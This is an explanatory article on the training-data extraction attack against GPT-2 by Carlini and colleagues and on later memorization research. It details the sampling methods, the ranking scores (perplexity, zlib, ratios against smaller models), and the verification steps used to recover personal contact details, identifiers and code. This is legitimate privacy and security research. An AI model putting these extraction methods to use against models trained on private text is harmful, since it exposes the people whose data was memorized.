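# Extracting Verbatim Training Data from GPT-2: The Attack of Carlini et al. (2021)

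## GPT-2 and what counts as memorized text

A training data extraction attack recovers passages of a language model's training text using only the model's responses to queries. In a well-known early demonstration in December 2020, twelve researchers from Google, OpenAI, Apple and four American universities extracted hundreds of such passages, word for word, from OpenAI's GPT-2. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) reported that the recovered text included names, phone numbers, email addresses, chat logs, source code and long random identifiers, and that some of it appeared in only one training document. They also claimed that larger models leak more than smaller ones, and that the attack would work on any language model, including models trained on private text. The paper was published at the USENIX Security Symposium, a computer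 security conference, in August 2021.

The significance of these claims depends on what "memorized" means. Any model that has learned English will produce many strings that also occur in its training data, and most of them would not count as leaks.

### How a language model scores and generates text

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next; GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

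$$\Pr(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

The probability of generating a passage is the product of its token probabilities, each conditioned on the preceding text, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of one half, the chance of generating the whole passage is about one in 10<sup>15</sup>. At nine tenths per token, it is about one in 200. A long verbatim passage is therefore very unlikely to appear in a model's output unless the model gave almost every token a probability close to one, either because the text is easy to predict or because the model learned that particular text in training.

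During training, developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the training text. In *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, Carlini (2020) gives the example of a model that confidently predicts "lamb" after "Mary had a little", but might predict "wombat" instead if one training document repeated "Mary had a little wombat" many times. The loss would be lowest for a model that had stored the right next token for every passage in the training set, but the quantity of text usually keeps training far from that point.

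To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt, and queries the model again with the longer text. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token instead, so a given prompt always yields the same continuation. Top-n sampling draws only from the n most likely tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one.

### GPT-2 and the expectation that it would not copy

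OpenAI introduced GPT-2 in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It released the model in stages, from the smaller versions up to the largest, GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was the main target of the attack. OpenAI lists 124 million parameters for GPT-2 Small and 355 million for Medium, while Carlini and colleagues give 117 or 124 million for Small and 334 or 345 million for Medium.

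Radford, Wu and colleagues built GPT-2's training set, WebText, from links posted on the discussion site Reddit. As they describe in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, they collected the pages behind outbound links that had earned at least 3 karma, Reddit's score of user votes. They excluded Wikipedia and links from after December 2017, which left slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text. They deduplicated by document, which would remove a second copy of a page but not a line repeated a hundred times within one page. Training ran for about 12 epochs, or full passes over the data, a figure that GPT-2's developers gave Carlini and colleagues privately.

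GPT-2 showed little overfitting despite making twelve passes over its training data. A model overfits when it predicts its training documents markedly better than similar documents that its developers held back for testing, which often means that it has learned the particular examples and not just the general pattern. GPT-2's training loss was only about 10% below its test loss at every size. Radford and colleagues judged that it still underfit WebText, since further training kept improving its predictions on held-out pages.

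Many people inferred that such models hardly copy at all. OpenAI told the US patent office in its *Comment Regarding Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection* that well-constructed systems "generally do not regenerate" more than a trivial part of any one work unchanged, and in a footnote it called such copying a symptom of overfitting. The Electronic Frontier Foundation used GPT-2 as its example of the technology in *USPTO Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2020). It described the likely copying from any one work by a tool trained on many as "at most, de minimis", meaning too little to matter legally.

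Some direct evidence supported this expectation. Radford and colleagues had prompted GPT-2 with held-out articles and counted how many eight-word runs in its continuations also occurred in WebText. Most continuations had an overlap below 1%, whereas the median for the real articles was 2.6%, so GPT-2 repeated its training text less often than human writers did by accident or quotation. However, they found that GPT-2 did copy texts that WebText contains many times. Given the first sentence and a half of the Gettysburg Address, which occurs in WebText about 40 times, GPT-2 reproduced the speech under greedy decoding, though under ordinary sampling it typically diverged from it within 100 to 200 tokens.

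A loss gap is an average, and a typical overlap rate is much like one, so neither is sensitive to a few extreme cases. Suppose GPT-2 had learned one training document in 10,000 so thoroughly that its loss there fell to zero. The average training loss would drop by only about 0.01%, too little to notice within a 10% gap, yet about 800 documents would be open to extraction. Carlini and colleagues based their attack on this possibility and looked for the few training examples with abnormally low loss. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) likewise treats overfitting as sufficient but not necessary for memorization. GPT-2 is not the cleanest counterexample to the older belief that overfitting is necessary, though, because that belief rested partly on models trained for a single epoch, and GPT-2 was trained for about twelve.

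### The attacker's access, aim and target

Attacks on the privacy of training data differ in what the attacker starts with and what the attack produces. In membership inference, the attacker already has a text and uses the model's behaviour to judge whether it was in the training data. Model inversion reconstructs a representative but inexact example, such as a fuzzy image of a person whom a face recognition model can identify. Extraction recovers the exact training text, which matters for something like a password that works only if every character is right. Carlini and colleagues use membership inference as one step in their extraction attack, to pick out likely copies of training data from a large amount of generated text.

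Before 2020, researchers had extracted text only from small models under artificial conditions, or had gone after secrets they knew about in advance. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) describes one of Carlini's earlier papers, which measured how well a model had memorized a specific sentence, such as one with a credit card number, that the researchers had planted in its training set. Nobody had planted sentences in GPT-2's training set, so Carlini et al. (2021) did not know what kind of text to look for.

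The attacker in Carlini et al. can send GPT-2 any text and obtain continuations and token probabilities, but cannot inspect the model's weights (its trained parameters) or its internal activations. Carlini and colleagues chose this limit even though OpenAI had published the weights. With it, the result also applies to models that outsiders can reach only through an interface, as was already the case with GPT-3, provided that the interface returns probabilities. The attacker tries to extract any training text, rather than the details of a chosen person, because the researchers wanted to learn how much language models memorize in general and did not want to give anyone a tool for targeting particular users. They rate an attack as stronger the more text it recovers, the longer the strings are, and the fewer training documents contain them.

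GPT-2 suited this purpose unusually well. Its training data came from the public web, so anything the attack recovered had already been public. Carlini points out that the most harmful case would be a public model with a private training set, but an experiment on such a model could itself expose private data. OpenAI had also never released the full WebText training set, which kept the researchers from tuning their attack to its contents, even by accident. However, OpenAI did publish a subset of WebText in 2019, and anyone could follow the documented method to collect much the same pages.

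### Extractable strings and k-eidetic memorization

Carlini and colleagues define memorization in two steps. Write $f_\theta(s' \mid c)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the string $s'$ after the prompt, or prefix, $c$. A string $s$ of length $N$ is *extractable* if there is some prefix $c$ for which

$$s=\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{s':\,|s'|=N} f_\theta(s'\mid c),$$

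that is, if some prompt makes $s$ the most likely continuation of its length. Nobody can check this literally for long strings, since GPT-2 has about 10<sup>235</sup> possible continuations of 50 tokens. The authors therefore allow a practical way of generating text, such as greedy decoding, to stand in for the exact maximum.

The second step brings in rarity. A string $s$ is *k-eidetic memorized* if it is extractable and occurs in at most $k$ documents of the training set $X$:

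$$|\{x\in X : s\subseteq x\}|\le k.$$

Eidetic memory is photographic memory, the ability to recall something after seeing it once. For GPT-2, one document is one web page. A string that meets the condition for $k=1$ also meets it for $k=5$, so the informative number is the smallest $k$ for which the condition holds. Carlini and colleagues don't say at what value memorization becomes harmful, but they consider smaller values more worrying. They also consider memorizing a long string worse than memorizing a short one, but leave length out of the definition for simplicity.

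In easy cases, the formal definition matches intuition. GPT-2 can spell common words, but each of them occurs in a vast number of documents, so $k$ is huge and the memorization is harmless. The same is true of the MIT licence, a standard software licence that GPT-2 reproduces in full, because text of this kind occurs thousands of times. But if GPT-2 produces a private person's phone number that only a handful of pages contain, $k$ is small, which fits the ordinary sense that something private has leaked.

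A city's zip code is harder to classify. When prompted with a street address in San Francisco, GPT-2 supplied 94107, a correct zip code for the city. This may not be eidetic memorization in any interesting sense, since that depends on how many pages mention the code, and the number is presumably high for a large city. A village's zip code might appear on only three pages. That harmless public fact would then get the same grade as the phone number, because the definition is based on rarity, which is only a rough guide to sensitivity.

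Carlini et al. recovered a random-looking 40-character string that occurs 311 times in the training data, always in the same document. Because $k$ counts documents, this is memorization with $k=1$, the strongest grade. Over 12 epochs, however, GPT-2 would have been trained on the string about 3,700 times, and such repetition makes memorization more likely. "Eidetic" is a misleading word for this, and a reader who takes $k=1$ to mean "seen once" will overestimate what GPT-2 did.

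In a footnote, Carlini et al. point out a more basic flaw. Many language models will repeat a given sentence when asked to. Every string is then the likely continuation of some prefix and so counts as extractable, even if it was not in the training data. Forbidding prompts that contain the string would not fix this, because a prompt can give the sentence in capitals and ask for it in lower case. The document count doesn't help either, since a string that occurs in no document satisfies "at most $k$" for every $k$.

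Carlini et al. use only short prompts so that a prompt cannot contain a long answer. This restricts the experiment but does not change their definition of memorized text. It also does not exclude text that a model could predict without having memorized it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Ho, Lemley and Liang, 2026) proposes addressing that problem through a comparison with similar text the model never saw.

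*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) separates two ideas that the 2020 definition joins. It treats memorization as a fact about a model's weights and extraction as a fact about its outputs, so a model can have memorized text that nobody manages to extract. The paper also requires a sufficiently long match, because a short one may be coincidence.

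The phrase "some prefix" also means that failed prompts can never show that a string is not extractable, since another prompt might still work, whereas one success is enough to show that it is. Researchers now commonly use a narrower test, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). They take 100 consecutive tokens from a training document, prompt the model with the first 50, and check whether it produces the other 50. This gives a definite answer for one prompt and one way of generating text, but it requires the training data, which Carlini and colleagues did not have.

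The definition based on document count is still used alongside the newer test. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) restates k-eidetic memorization and works with passages that occur only once in the training set. However, $k$ does not always refer to a number of documents. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025), $k$ is the number of tokens in the prompt. The paper credits this usage to the GPT-2 extraction paper, which uses $k$ for a number of documents.

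## Generating samples and ranking them

An attacker who cannot see a model's training data must get the model to generate a lot of text, then guess which parts it memorized. Carlini and colleagues began with the simplest method for each step. These methods recovered only text that was common on the web, and their failures led the researchers to the approach used in their main experiment.

### The simple attack and its two failures

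The first prompt was a single special token that marks the start of a text, which is as close to an empty prompt as GPT-2 allows. From it, GPT-2 XL generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens each, using top-n sampling with n = 40. The researchers hoped that drawing likely tokens would produce likely sequences, and that many of those would be memorized.

They then sorted the samples by perplexity. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to token $i$ after the tokens before it, the perplexity of a text of $N$ tokens is

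$$\mathcal{P}=(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_N)^{-1/N}.$$

The logarithm of a text's perplexity, called the log-perplexity, is the model's average loss per token. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and it falls to its lowest possible value, 1, when every token has a probability of one. Sorting by perplexity is a basic form of membership inference, since models tend to give text from their training data a higher probability than other text.

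The samples with the lowest perplexity included memorized text, such as the MIT licence, the user guidelines of the streaming site Vaughn Live, and the Twitter handles and email addresses of well-known people. But all of it had probably occurred many times in the training data, so none of it was eidetic memorization for a small $k$.

One problem was a lack of variety. Several hundred of the 200,000 samples were copies of the Vaughn Live guidelines. Top-n sampling from an empty prompt only produces text that is likely from its first token, so it keeps repeating the same few documents.

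The other problem was false positives, most of which were repetitive text such as "I love you" over and over. After a few repetitions, GPT-2 gives the next one a very high probability, so long repetitive text has a very low perplexity even if no training document contains it.

### Two ways to get more varied samples

To vary the openings, the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Before a language model's output becomes probabilities, it is a list of numbers called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. With logits $z$ and temperature $t$, the probability of token $i$ is

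$$\frac{\exp(z_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/t)}.$$

At $t=1$ these are the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher temperature brings them closer together. If one token is 1,000 times as likely as another at $t=1$, it is only about twice as likely at $t=10$. A high temperature makes the text much more varied, but keeping it high throughout would soon lead the model away from any memorized passage it had started. Carlini and colleagues therefore lowered the temperature from 10 to 1 over the first 20 tokens. This allowed widely varied openings, after which GPT-2 could follow a memorized passage if it had reached one.

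Even at a high temperature, GPT-2 is unlikely to generate some openings that are common on real web pages, so the third method used prompts from the web. The researchers collected 50 MB of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and removed HTML, JavaScript and repeated lines. They then gave GPT-2 between 5 and 10 tokens of this text at a time and generated the continuation with top-n sampling, as before.

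Carlini et al. avoided Reddit links, the source of WebText, so that few prompts would come from GPT-2's own training documents. They acknowledge that there may have been some overlap, but argue that it was rare and that ten tokens reveal little. The need for text similar to the training data is a greater limitation for attacks on other models. GPT-2 was trained on public web pages, so similar text was easy to find, but an attacker might have nothing comparable for a model trained on, say, a company's internal email.

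### Six scores for picking out memorized text

Each method produced 200,000 samples, and the researchers ranked each set by six different scores. On all six, a lower value suggests memorization.

The baseline score was **Perplexity** under GPT-2 XL. The next two scores, **Small** and **Medium**, divide the log-perplexity under XL by the log-perplexity under GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, respectively. Any competent language model can easily predict repeated phrases and trivial sequences such as the numbers from 1 to 100, so both models have a low log-perplexity on them and the ratio is close to one. If XL has memorized a rare passage and the smaller model has not, the ratio is much lower. A second model trained on separate data would also work, since it would be unlikely to have memorized the same rare text. GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium were also trained on WebText, but the researchers expected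 them to have memorized less of it.

The **zlib** score replaces the second model with a compression program. It divides the log-perplexity under XL by the zlib entropy, the number of bits in the compressed text. zlib stores a repeated stretch as a short reference to its earlier occurrence, so looping text compresses to very few bits and its score goes up. A passage that is easy for GPT-2 to predict but hard to compress gets a low score.

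The **lowercase** score uses only GPT-2 XL. It divides the perplexity of the original text by the perplexity of the same text in lower case. If the model has memorized a headline or an error log with its capitals, lowercasing it can make it much harder to predict. Lowercasing should have less effect on text that is easy to predict because it is repetitive.

The **window** score is the lowest perplexity in any run of 50 consecutive tokens. It addresses a different error, in which unpredictable text around a short memorized passage raises the sample's overall perplexity. It does not filter out repetition, since 50 tokens of repeated text would also get a very low score.

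An example with invented numbers shows how the ratios change the ranking. Suppose that one sample is a repeated phrase and another is a block of contact details that GPT-2 XL has memorized:

| | Repeated phrase | Contact block |
|---|---:|---:|
| Log-perplexity, GPT-2 XL | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Log-perplexity, GPT-2 Small | 0.12 | 2.40 |
| zlib entropy | 320 bits | 2,400 bits |
| XL divided by Small | 0.83 | 0.125 |
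| XL divided by zlib, per 1,000 bits | 0.31 | 0.125 |

Perplexity alone ranks the phrase (1.11) ahead of the contact block (1.35). The ratio that compares XL with GPT-2 Small reverses the order, because Small predicts the phrase nearly as well as XL does but gives the contact block's tokens a typical probability of only 9%, compared with 74% under XL. The zlib ratio also ranks the contact block first, because the block compresses to 300 bytes and the phrase to 40.

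### Choosing the candidates

Carlini and colleagues combined three ways of generating text with six scores for ranking it, which gave 18 configurations. From the 1,000 best-ranked samples in each, they selected 100 candidates, or 1,800 in all. They selected more heavily from the top of each list. The share of candidates with a rank of $r$ or better was about $\sqrt{r/1000}$, so about 32 of the 100 came from the first 100 ranks and half came from the first 250. The hit rates therefore cover samples from across the top 1,000, and the best-ranked samples alone may have had a higher hit rate.

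The researchers also removed near-duplicates, so that hundreds of copies of one page would not count as separate successes. They split each sample into overlapping sequences of three words. If at least half of a sample's sequences, counting repeats, also occurred in another sample, they treated the first sample as a duplicate.

The table gives the number of hits among the 100 candidates in each configuration. A hit is a sample that the researchers judged to contain memorized text after searching the web and checking against OpenAI's training data.

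| Score | Web-text prompts | Empty prompt, top-n | Falling temperature |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| zlib | 67 | 59 | 46 |
| Lowercase | 60 | 53 | 22 |
| Small | 58 | 41 | 42 |
| Window | 58 | 33 | 28 |
| Medium | 45 | 38 | 33 |
| Perplexity | 39 | 9 | 3 |
| Different samples found | 273 | 191 | 140 |

Each total in the last row is lower than the sum of its column because different scores sometimes picked the same sample. The totals add up to 604 memorized samples.

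The best configuration, web-text prompts ranked by zlib, had 67 hits. Perplexity alone had the fewest hits in every column. Web-text prompts gave the most hits with every score, and with perplexity they raised the number from 9 to 39, so the prompts mattered as well as the ranking.

Sampling with a falling temperature produced fewer hits than the plain empty prompt on five of the six scores and only one more on the sixth, so the table is little evidence that it improved on the baseline. It did find different material, including most of the religious texts that the attack recovered.

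### The most precise score was not the best at finding rare text

Counting hits gives a software licence and a private identifier equal weight. Carlini and colleagues wanted rare text most of all, and the clearest examples were high-entropy strings, random-looking sequences that no model could guess from a general knowledge of language. Ranking by the zlib score produced only 1 of these, although it had the most hits overall. The Small score produced 13 and the Medium score 10. The window score produced 8, although it had fewer hits than zlib under every way of generating text.

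Much of the text zlib found was common, such as news headlines, licences, and strings from forums and wikis. This is probably because zlib measures repetition within a sample, not how often the sample occurs on the web. A licence that appears on thousands of pages does not repeat itself much, so it compresses about as well as other prose. If GPT-2 XL can predict it almost perfectly, it gets a low zlib score. GPT-2 Small has probably learned such a common licence too, so the Small ratio would not fall as far.

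The table of hits therefore understates how useful the Small score is to an attacker looking for secrets. However, that score requires a suitable second model. OpenAI had published several sizes of GPT-2, all trained on the same data, but the owner of a private model might not publish a smaller version. zlib is free and works with any model that returns token probabilities.

### Later tests of the scores

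Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine tested three of the six scores on a different extraction task in December 2025. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, they used GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and 1,000 passages of 100 tokens from its training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage, generated 20 continuations, ranked these with eleven scores, and counted how often the top-ranked continuation matched the real one exactly.

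With a tuned combination of sampling settings, ranking by plain likelihood, which gives the same order as perplexity here, put the right continuation first for 50.8% of passages. The figure was 50.1% for zlib, 43.7% for lowercase and only 51.0% for the best of the eleven scores. On a larger set of 15,000 passages, it was 49.0% for likelihood, 48.7% for zlib and 42.1% for lowercase.

The results differ from those on GPT-2, where zlib had far more hits than perplexity, partly because the tasks differ. Al Sahili and colleagues ranked rival continuations of the same prompt. These usually share a subject and format and are all the same length, so there is little difference in complexity for zlib to correct. The GPT-2 attack ranked 200,000 unrelated samples, from endlessly repeating text to source code, and nobody knew in advance whether any given one matched the training data.

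They also ran a second test, closer to the GPT-2 problem. They took the top-ranked continuation for each of the 15,000 prompts and used the scores to separate the right continuations from the wrong ones, which meant comparing different texts. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen right continuation above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Likelihood scored 0.833, zlib 0.829 and lowercase 0.683. zlib had no clear advantage here either, although every prompt still came from the training data. They did not test a comparison with a smaller model, so we don't know how well the Small and Medium scores would have done.

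Low perplexity is not a reliable sign of memorization in every kind of model. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) applied extraction to models of genetic sequences, where the extracted sequences tended to have higher perplexity. Ranking all 11,100 outcomes from highest to lowest perplexity gave an AUC of 0.833, though only 39 of them were extractions. Repetitive output might explain the reversal, because it has low perplexity whether or not the model memorized it.

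### Membership inference and extraction can disagree

All six scores are forms of membership inference, and the attack used them only on text that GPT-2 had generated. Judging whether an arbitrary document was in the training data is harder. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested a much more thorough version of the comparison with a second model. For each attack, they trained 128 reference models with GPT-2's architecture on different random halves of a dataset. They could then compare the target model, on any text, with models that were trained on that text and models that were not.

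Even so, the AUC stayed below 0.7 when they trained models in the usual way, with one pass over the data. More passes made the attack easier, and for a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one epoch to 0.797 after ten. GPT-2 was trained for about twelve epochs, which probably made it an easier target than a model trained for one.

Hayes and colleagues then took the 1,000 samples most vulnerable to this attack on a 140-million-parameter model, prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each, and measured how likely it was to produce the next 50. They found no correlation between vulnerability to membership inference and vulnerability to extraction.

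Membership inference can succeed if training made a text slightly easier to predict, whereas extraction requires the model to give nearly every token a high probability. As an invented example, suppose training lowers the loss on a passage from 3.0 to 2.9 per token. A comparison with good reference models might reveal the difference, but the chance of generating 50 tokens of the passage verbatim would still be about one in 10<sup>63</sup>.

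The final version of *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* also reports that many of the attack's decisions about individual texts are unstable. The researchers trained 127 models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which controls the order of the training examples. When the attack was set to wrongly flag 2% of unseen texts as training data, its decisions on about 18% of the training texts were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips across these models.

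A controlled experiment from October 2026 supports using a second model more than it supports using zlib. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They inserted one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents into the training data. For documents that the model saw once, scores that use no reference model, such as zlib, had AUCs within 0.07 of chance. Comparison with the institute's own model, trained on the same data apart from the replaced passages, raised the AUC to 0.767, but identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. When the researchers inserted scientific papers several times, detection began to catch most of them somewhere between four and eight exposures.

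These weak results are compatible with 67 hits out of 100. An AUC is calculated over every document, including the many that barely changed the model. Carlini and colleagues examined only the top-ranked of 200,000 samples generated by GPT-2, and much of the text they found had occurred many times in training. Their hit rates show how well the scores rank that unusual material, but are little evidence of how well zlib would identify an ordinary web page as training data.

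Ranking finished samples also cannot recover a passage that the model never generates. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, moved the comparison with a second model into the generation step. Under greedy decoding, one wrong token can end an otherwise correct copy. Their method favours tokens to which the target model assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. The reference model can be a smaller one from the same family. Given more than 100 tokens of a training text, the method recovered some ten-token continuations that greedy decoding misses because the right token was not the model's first choice at one or two positions.

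## Checking the candidates with OpenAI and what was recovered

After ranking, Carlini and colleagues had 1,800 samples that looked memorized. To confirm that a sample was a copy, they had to find the same text in GPT-2's training data, which they did not have.

### The web search and the training-data check

One of four authors read each sample and searched Google for parts of it. A sample passed if some "non-trivial" part of it appeared word for word on a web page. The researchers give no minimum length for a match, so the author checking the sample had to judge whether it counted.

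The web search can wrongly accept a sample, because the web is far larger than WebText and a short match may just be a common phrase. It can also miss text whose page has gone offline or that Google never indexed, and it probably did. GPT-2 produced several working web addresses that the researchers could not trace to a source and left out of their count. They also could not trace a long string in base64, an encoding that turns arbitrary data into letters and digits. The string decoded to what looks like the path of an image file.

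For the second check, Carlini et al. sent all 1,800 samples to OpenAI, which had the training set. OpenAI searched for three-word sequences instead of whole passages, to allow for differences in how the text was split into tokens. It counted a passage as confirmed if all its three-word sequences occurred close together in the training data.

A search of this kind should find any passage that is in the training data, but it can also produce false matches. For example, a log file with the lines "the server could not start" and "could not start the job" contains every three-word sequence in "the server could not start the job", even though that sentence is not in the file. The check also could not recover memorized passages that the human readers had missed.

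For some strings, OpenAI separately searched the whole dataset for exact matches and counted the occurrences. This count is needed to establish $k$, the number of training documents that contain a string. A confirmed sample was not necessarily rare in the training data.

The checks confirmed that 604 different samples, or 33.5% of the 1,800 candidates, contained memorized training data. That is 0.1% of the 600,000 samples GPT-2 generated. Carlini and colleagues call this share an extremely loose lower bound because they read only the 1,800 candidates.

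### What the 604 samples contained

The researchers sorted the confirmed samples by hand. The largest categories, and some smaller ones that matter for privacy or for judging the evidence, were:

| Category | Samples |
|---|---:|
| US and international news | 109 |
| Log files and error reports | 79 |
| Licences, terms of use and copyright notices | 54 |
| Lists of named items, such as countries or games | 54 |
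| Forum and wiki entries | 53 |
| Working web addresses | 50 |
| Named individuals, outside news | 46 |
| Promotional text | 45 |
| High-entropy strings | 35 |
| Contact details | 32 |
| Source code | 31 |
| Configuration files | 30 |
| Religious texts | 25 |
| Pseudonyms | 15 |
| Lists of numbers | 10 |

A sample can belong to several categories, so the counts add up to more than 604. They are also approximate. The paper's breakdown by prompting method lists 86 log files from web-text prompts alone, but its total for all methods is 79.

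Most of this material was harmless, and much of it was common. Of the 32 samples with contact details, 16 had details for businesses and 16 for private individuals. Wallace and colleagues say that about 13% of the samples contained names or contact details, which matches the combined total of the 46 samples with names and the 32 with contact details if no sample is in both groups.

### Personal data, identifiers and code

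In the paper's main example, a short piece of web text prompted GPT-2 to produce one person's full name, work address, email address, phone number and fax number, all correct. Wallace and colleagues found these details on only six web pages. Before publication, the researchers got the person's permission to use the example, which they printed with the details partly masked. They also masked other people's details, but acknowledge that this protection is incomplete because anyone who learns of the attack can repeat it on the public model.

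GPT-2 produced some personal data that appears in only one training document, including the usernames of six people in a chat log. It also produced links from John Podesta's leaked emails, which WikiLeaks had published. These links also appear in only one training document, but that document may repeat a link dozens of times because email replies quote earlier messages.

The UUID, a 128-bit identifier, is a clearer case of memorization because it has no meaning that a model could infer it from. A Google search found it in three documents, one of which was in GPT-2's training set. It was one of 21 number sequences that the researchers estimated, by hand from each string's format, to have at least 50 bits of entropy, so a guesser would face at least 2<sup>50</sup> equally likely possibilities. The exact searches showed that nine of the random-looking strings appeared in only one document each.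 The longest of these had 87 characters and occurred ten times in its document.

The samples were only 256 tokens long, so the researchers also tested whether GPT-2 could continue some of them. Greedy decoding often failed on long passages, so they used a method similar to beam search, which keeps several of the most likely continuations at each step. This extended one code snippet to an entire file of 1,450 lines, which Carlini and colleagues describe as verbatim source code from GitHub. Wallace and colleagues describe a video game's configuration file, of which GPT-2 produced 1,446 lines when given the first two, with over 99% of the characters correct. The similar lengths suggest that this is the same file, in which case "verbatim" slightly overstates the result. GPT-2 also produced 264 lines of the Bitcoin client's code with six small mistakes.

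GPT-2 almost never reproduced the authorship notice or terms of use along with the code. These are often at the top of a file or in a separate licence file, so a user who sees only a passage copied from the middle can't tell who wrote it or on what terms they may use it.

Some of the recovered text was no longer on its original web page, and the researchers could identify it only because Google still had a cached copy. Part of it was trivial, such as error logs from a badly configured server that someone had later fixed, but deleting a page does not remove what a published model has already learned from it.

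### Public data outside its setting

Everything GPT-2 leaked had been on the public web, so the leaks did little harm to privacy if privacy means secrecy. Carlini and colleagues also consider a broader view, contextual integrity, which they take from a 2004 article by Helen Nissenbaum. On this view, people share information in a particular setting and for a particular use, and moving it elsewhere can violate their privacy even if the information was never secret.

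The person in the main example had published the contact details for a software project. A customer service chatbot built on GPT-2 might give the same phone number to a stranger who asked about something else. Wallace and colleagues compare this with a search engine, which also collects personal data from the web but displays it in a well-defined place, the search results.

Carlini et al. also describe a chat about transgender rights that GPT-2 invented between two real users. Their usernames appear only twice on the web, both times in private chat logs leaked as part of a harassment campaign.

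GPT-2 can also combine true information into a false statement about a real person. One sample was a news story about a real murder that named the victim of an unrelated crime as the killer. Another began with the memorized biography of a pornography producer and then described a fashion model as a pornographic actress. The definition of $k$-eidetic memorization was designed for leaks of rare text, so it does not cover these false statements, which appear in no training document. They could still do more damage than a correctly copied phone number.

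Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2021 that memorization could have legal consequences. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and to keep it secure. The group thought a model that memorizes such data probably does not keep it secure. They considered it unsettled whether a person could have their data removed from a training set, and whether the developer would then have to retrain the model.

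Models can output memorized training data even when no one is trying to extract it. The researchers found at least one memorized training example among 1,000 GPT-3 samples that OpenAI had published.

### Comparing training text with unseen text

A model might generate a passage from its training data without having memorized it, because it might have predicted the same words even if it had never seen the passage. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (July 2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues proposed measuring how often this happens with a matched comparison, which runs the same extraction test on training passages and on similar passages that the model never saw.

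They used OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the model's training cutoff. For each passage, they gave the model 50 tokens and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 10 or the next 50 exactly:

| Length of ending | Training passages reproduced | Floor from unseen passages |
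|---|---:|---:|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The floor estimates how often the test would flag text that the model had not memorized. For 10-token endings, it is about a quarter of the rate for training passages, so a researcher who tested only training text would attribute too much to memorization. For 50-token endings, the floor comes from a single match, in which the supposedly new passage reused older text, so the true floor is probably lower.

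Greedy decoding only shows whether a passage matched. For a finer test, Cooper and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would generate each ending when sampling from its 40 most likely tokens at each step. Let $w_1,\ldots,w_N$ be the unseen passages and $s$ the passage to be judged. The test calculates

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\operatorname{score}(w_i)\ge\operatorname{score}(s)\}}{N+1},$$

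where the score is that probability. A small $\hat p(s)$ means that hardly any unseen passage scored as high as $s$. The researchers choose an acceptable rate of false positives, such as 0.1%, and claim memorization only if $\hat p(s)$ is no higher than that.

At a false positive rate of about 0.1%, a 10-token ending needed a probability above 0.95 to pass, because the model could predict many unseen endings of that length. A 50-token ending needed a probability of only about nine in a million. After subtracting the expected false positives, 1.06% of the training passages showed evidence of memorization with the short ending and 2.64% with the long one, even though the longer test produced fewer exact matches.

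The comparison also addresses the flaw that Carlini and colleagues noted in their own definition, that a model told to repeat a sentence can "extract" any sentence. Cooper and colleagues told the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 training passages and 3,000 unseen ones. It succeeded on 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the unseen ones. Since the model did just as well on unseen passages, its success is not evidence of memorization, and such prompts don't need to be banned. The same reasoning applies to endlessly repeated phrases, which Carlini and colleagues had to filter out with zlib or a second model.

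The result depends on how well the unseen passages match the training passages. If the unseen ones are harder to predict for a reason other than being unseen, the threshold will be too low and the test will overestimate memorization. The threshold will be too high if some of them contain old text. Cooper and colleagues found 12 such passages among their 5,000, and removing them raised the estimated memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting.

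They also propose that text should count as extractable only if the model can produce it within a realistic number of attempts. They found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later novel by the same author for comparison. But passages covering only 12.3% of the book had at least a 95% chance of appearing verbatim within 100,000 attempts each. The GPT-2 samples easily meet the requirement of a realistic number of attempts, because GPT-2 had already generated them.

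### Can a model complete text it never saw?

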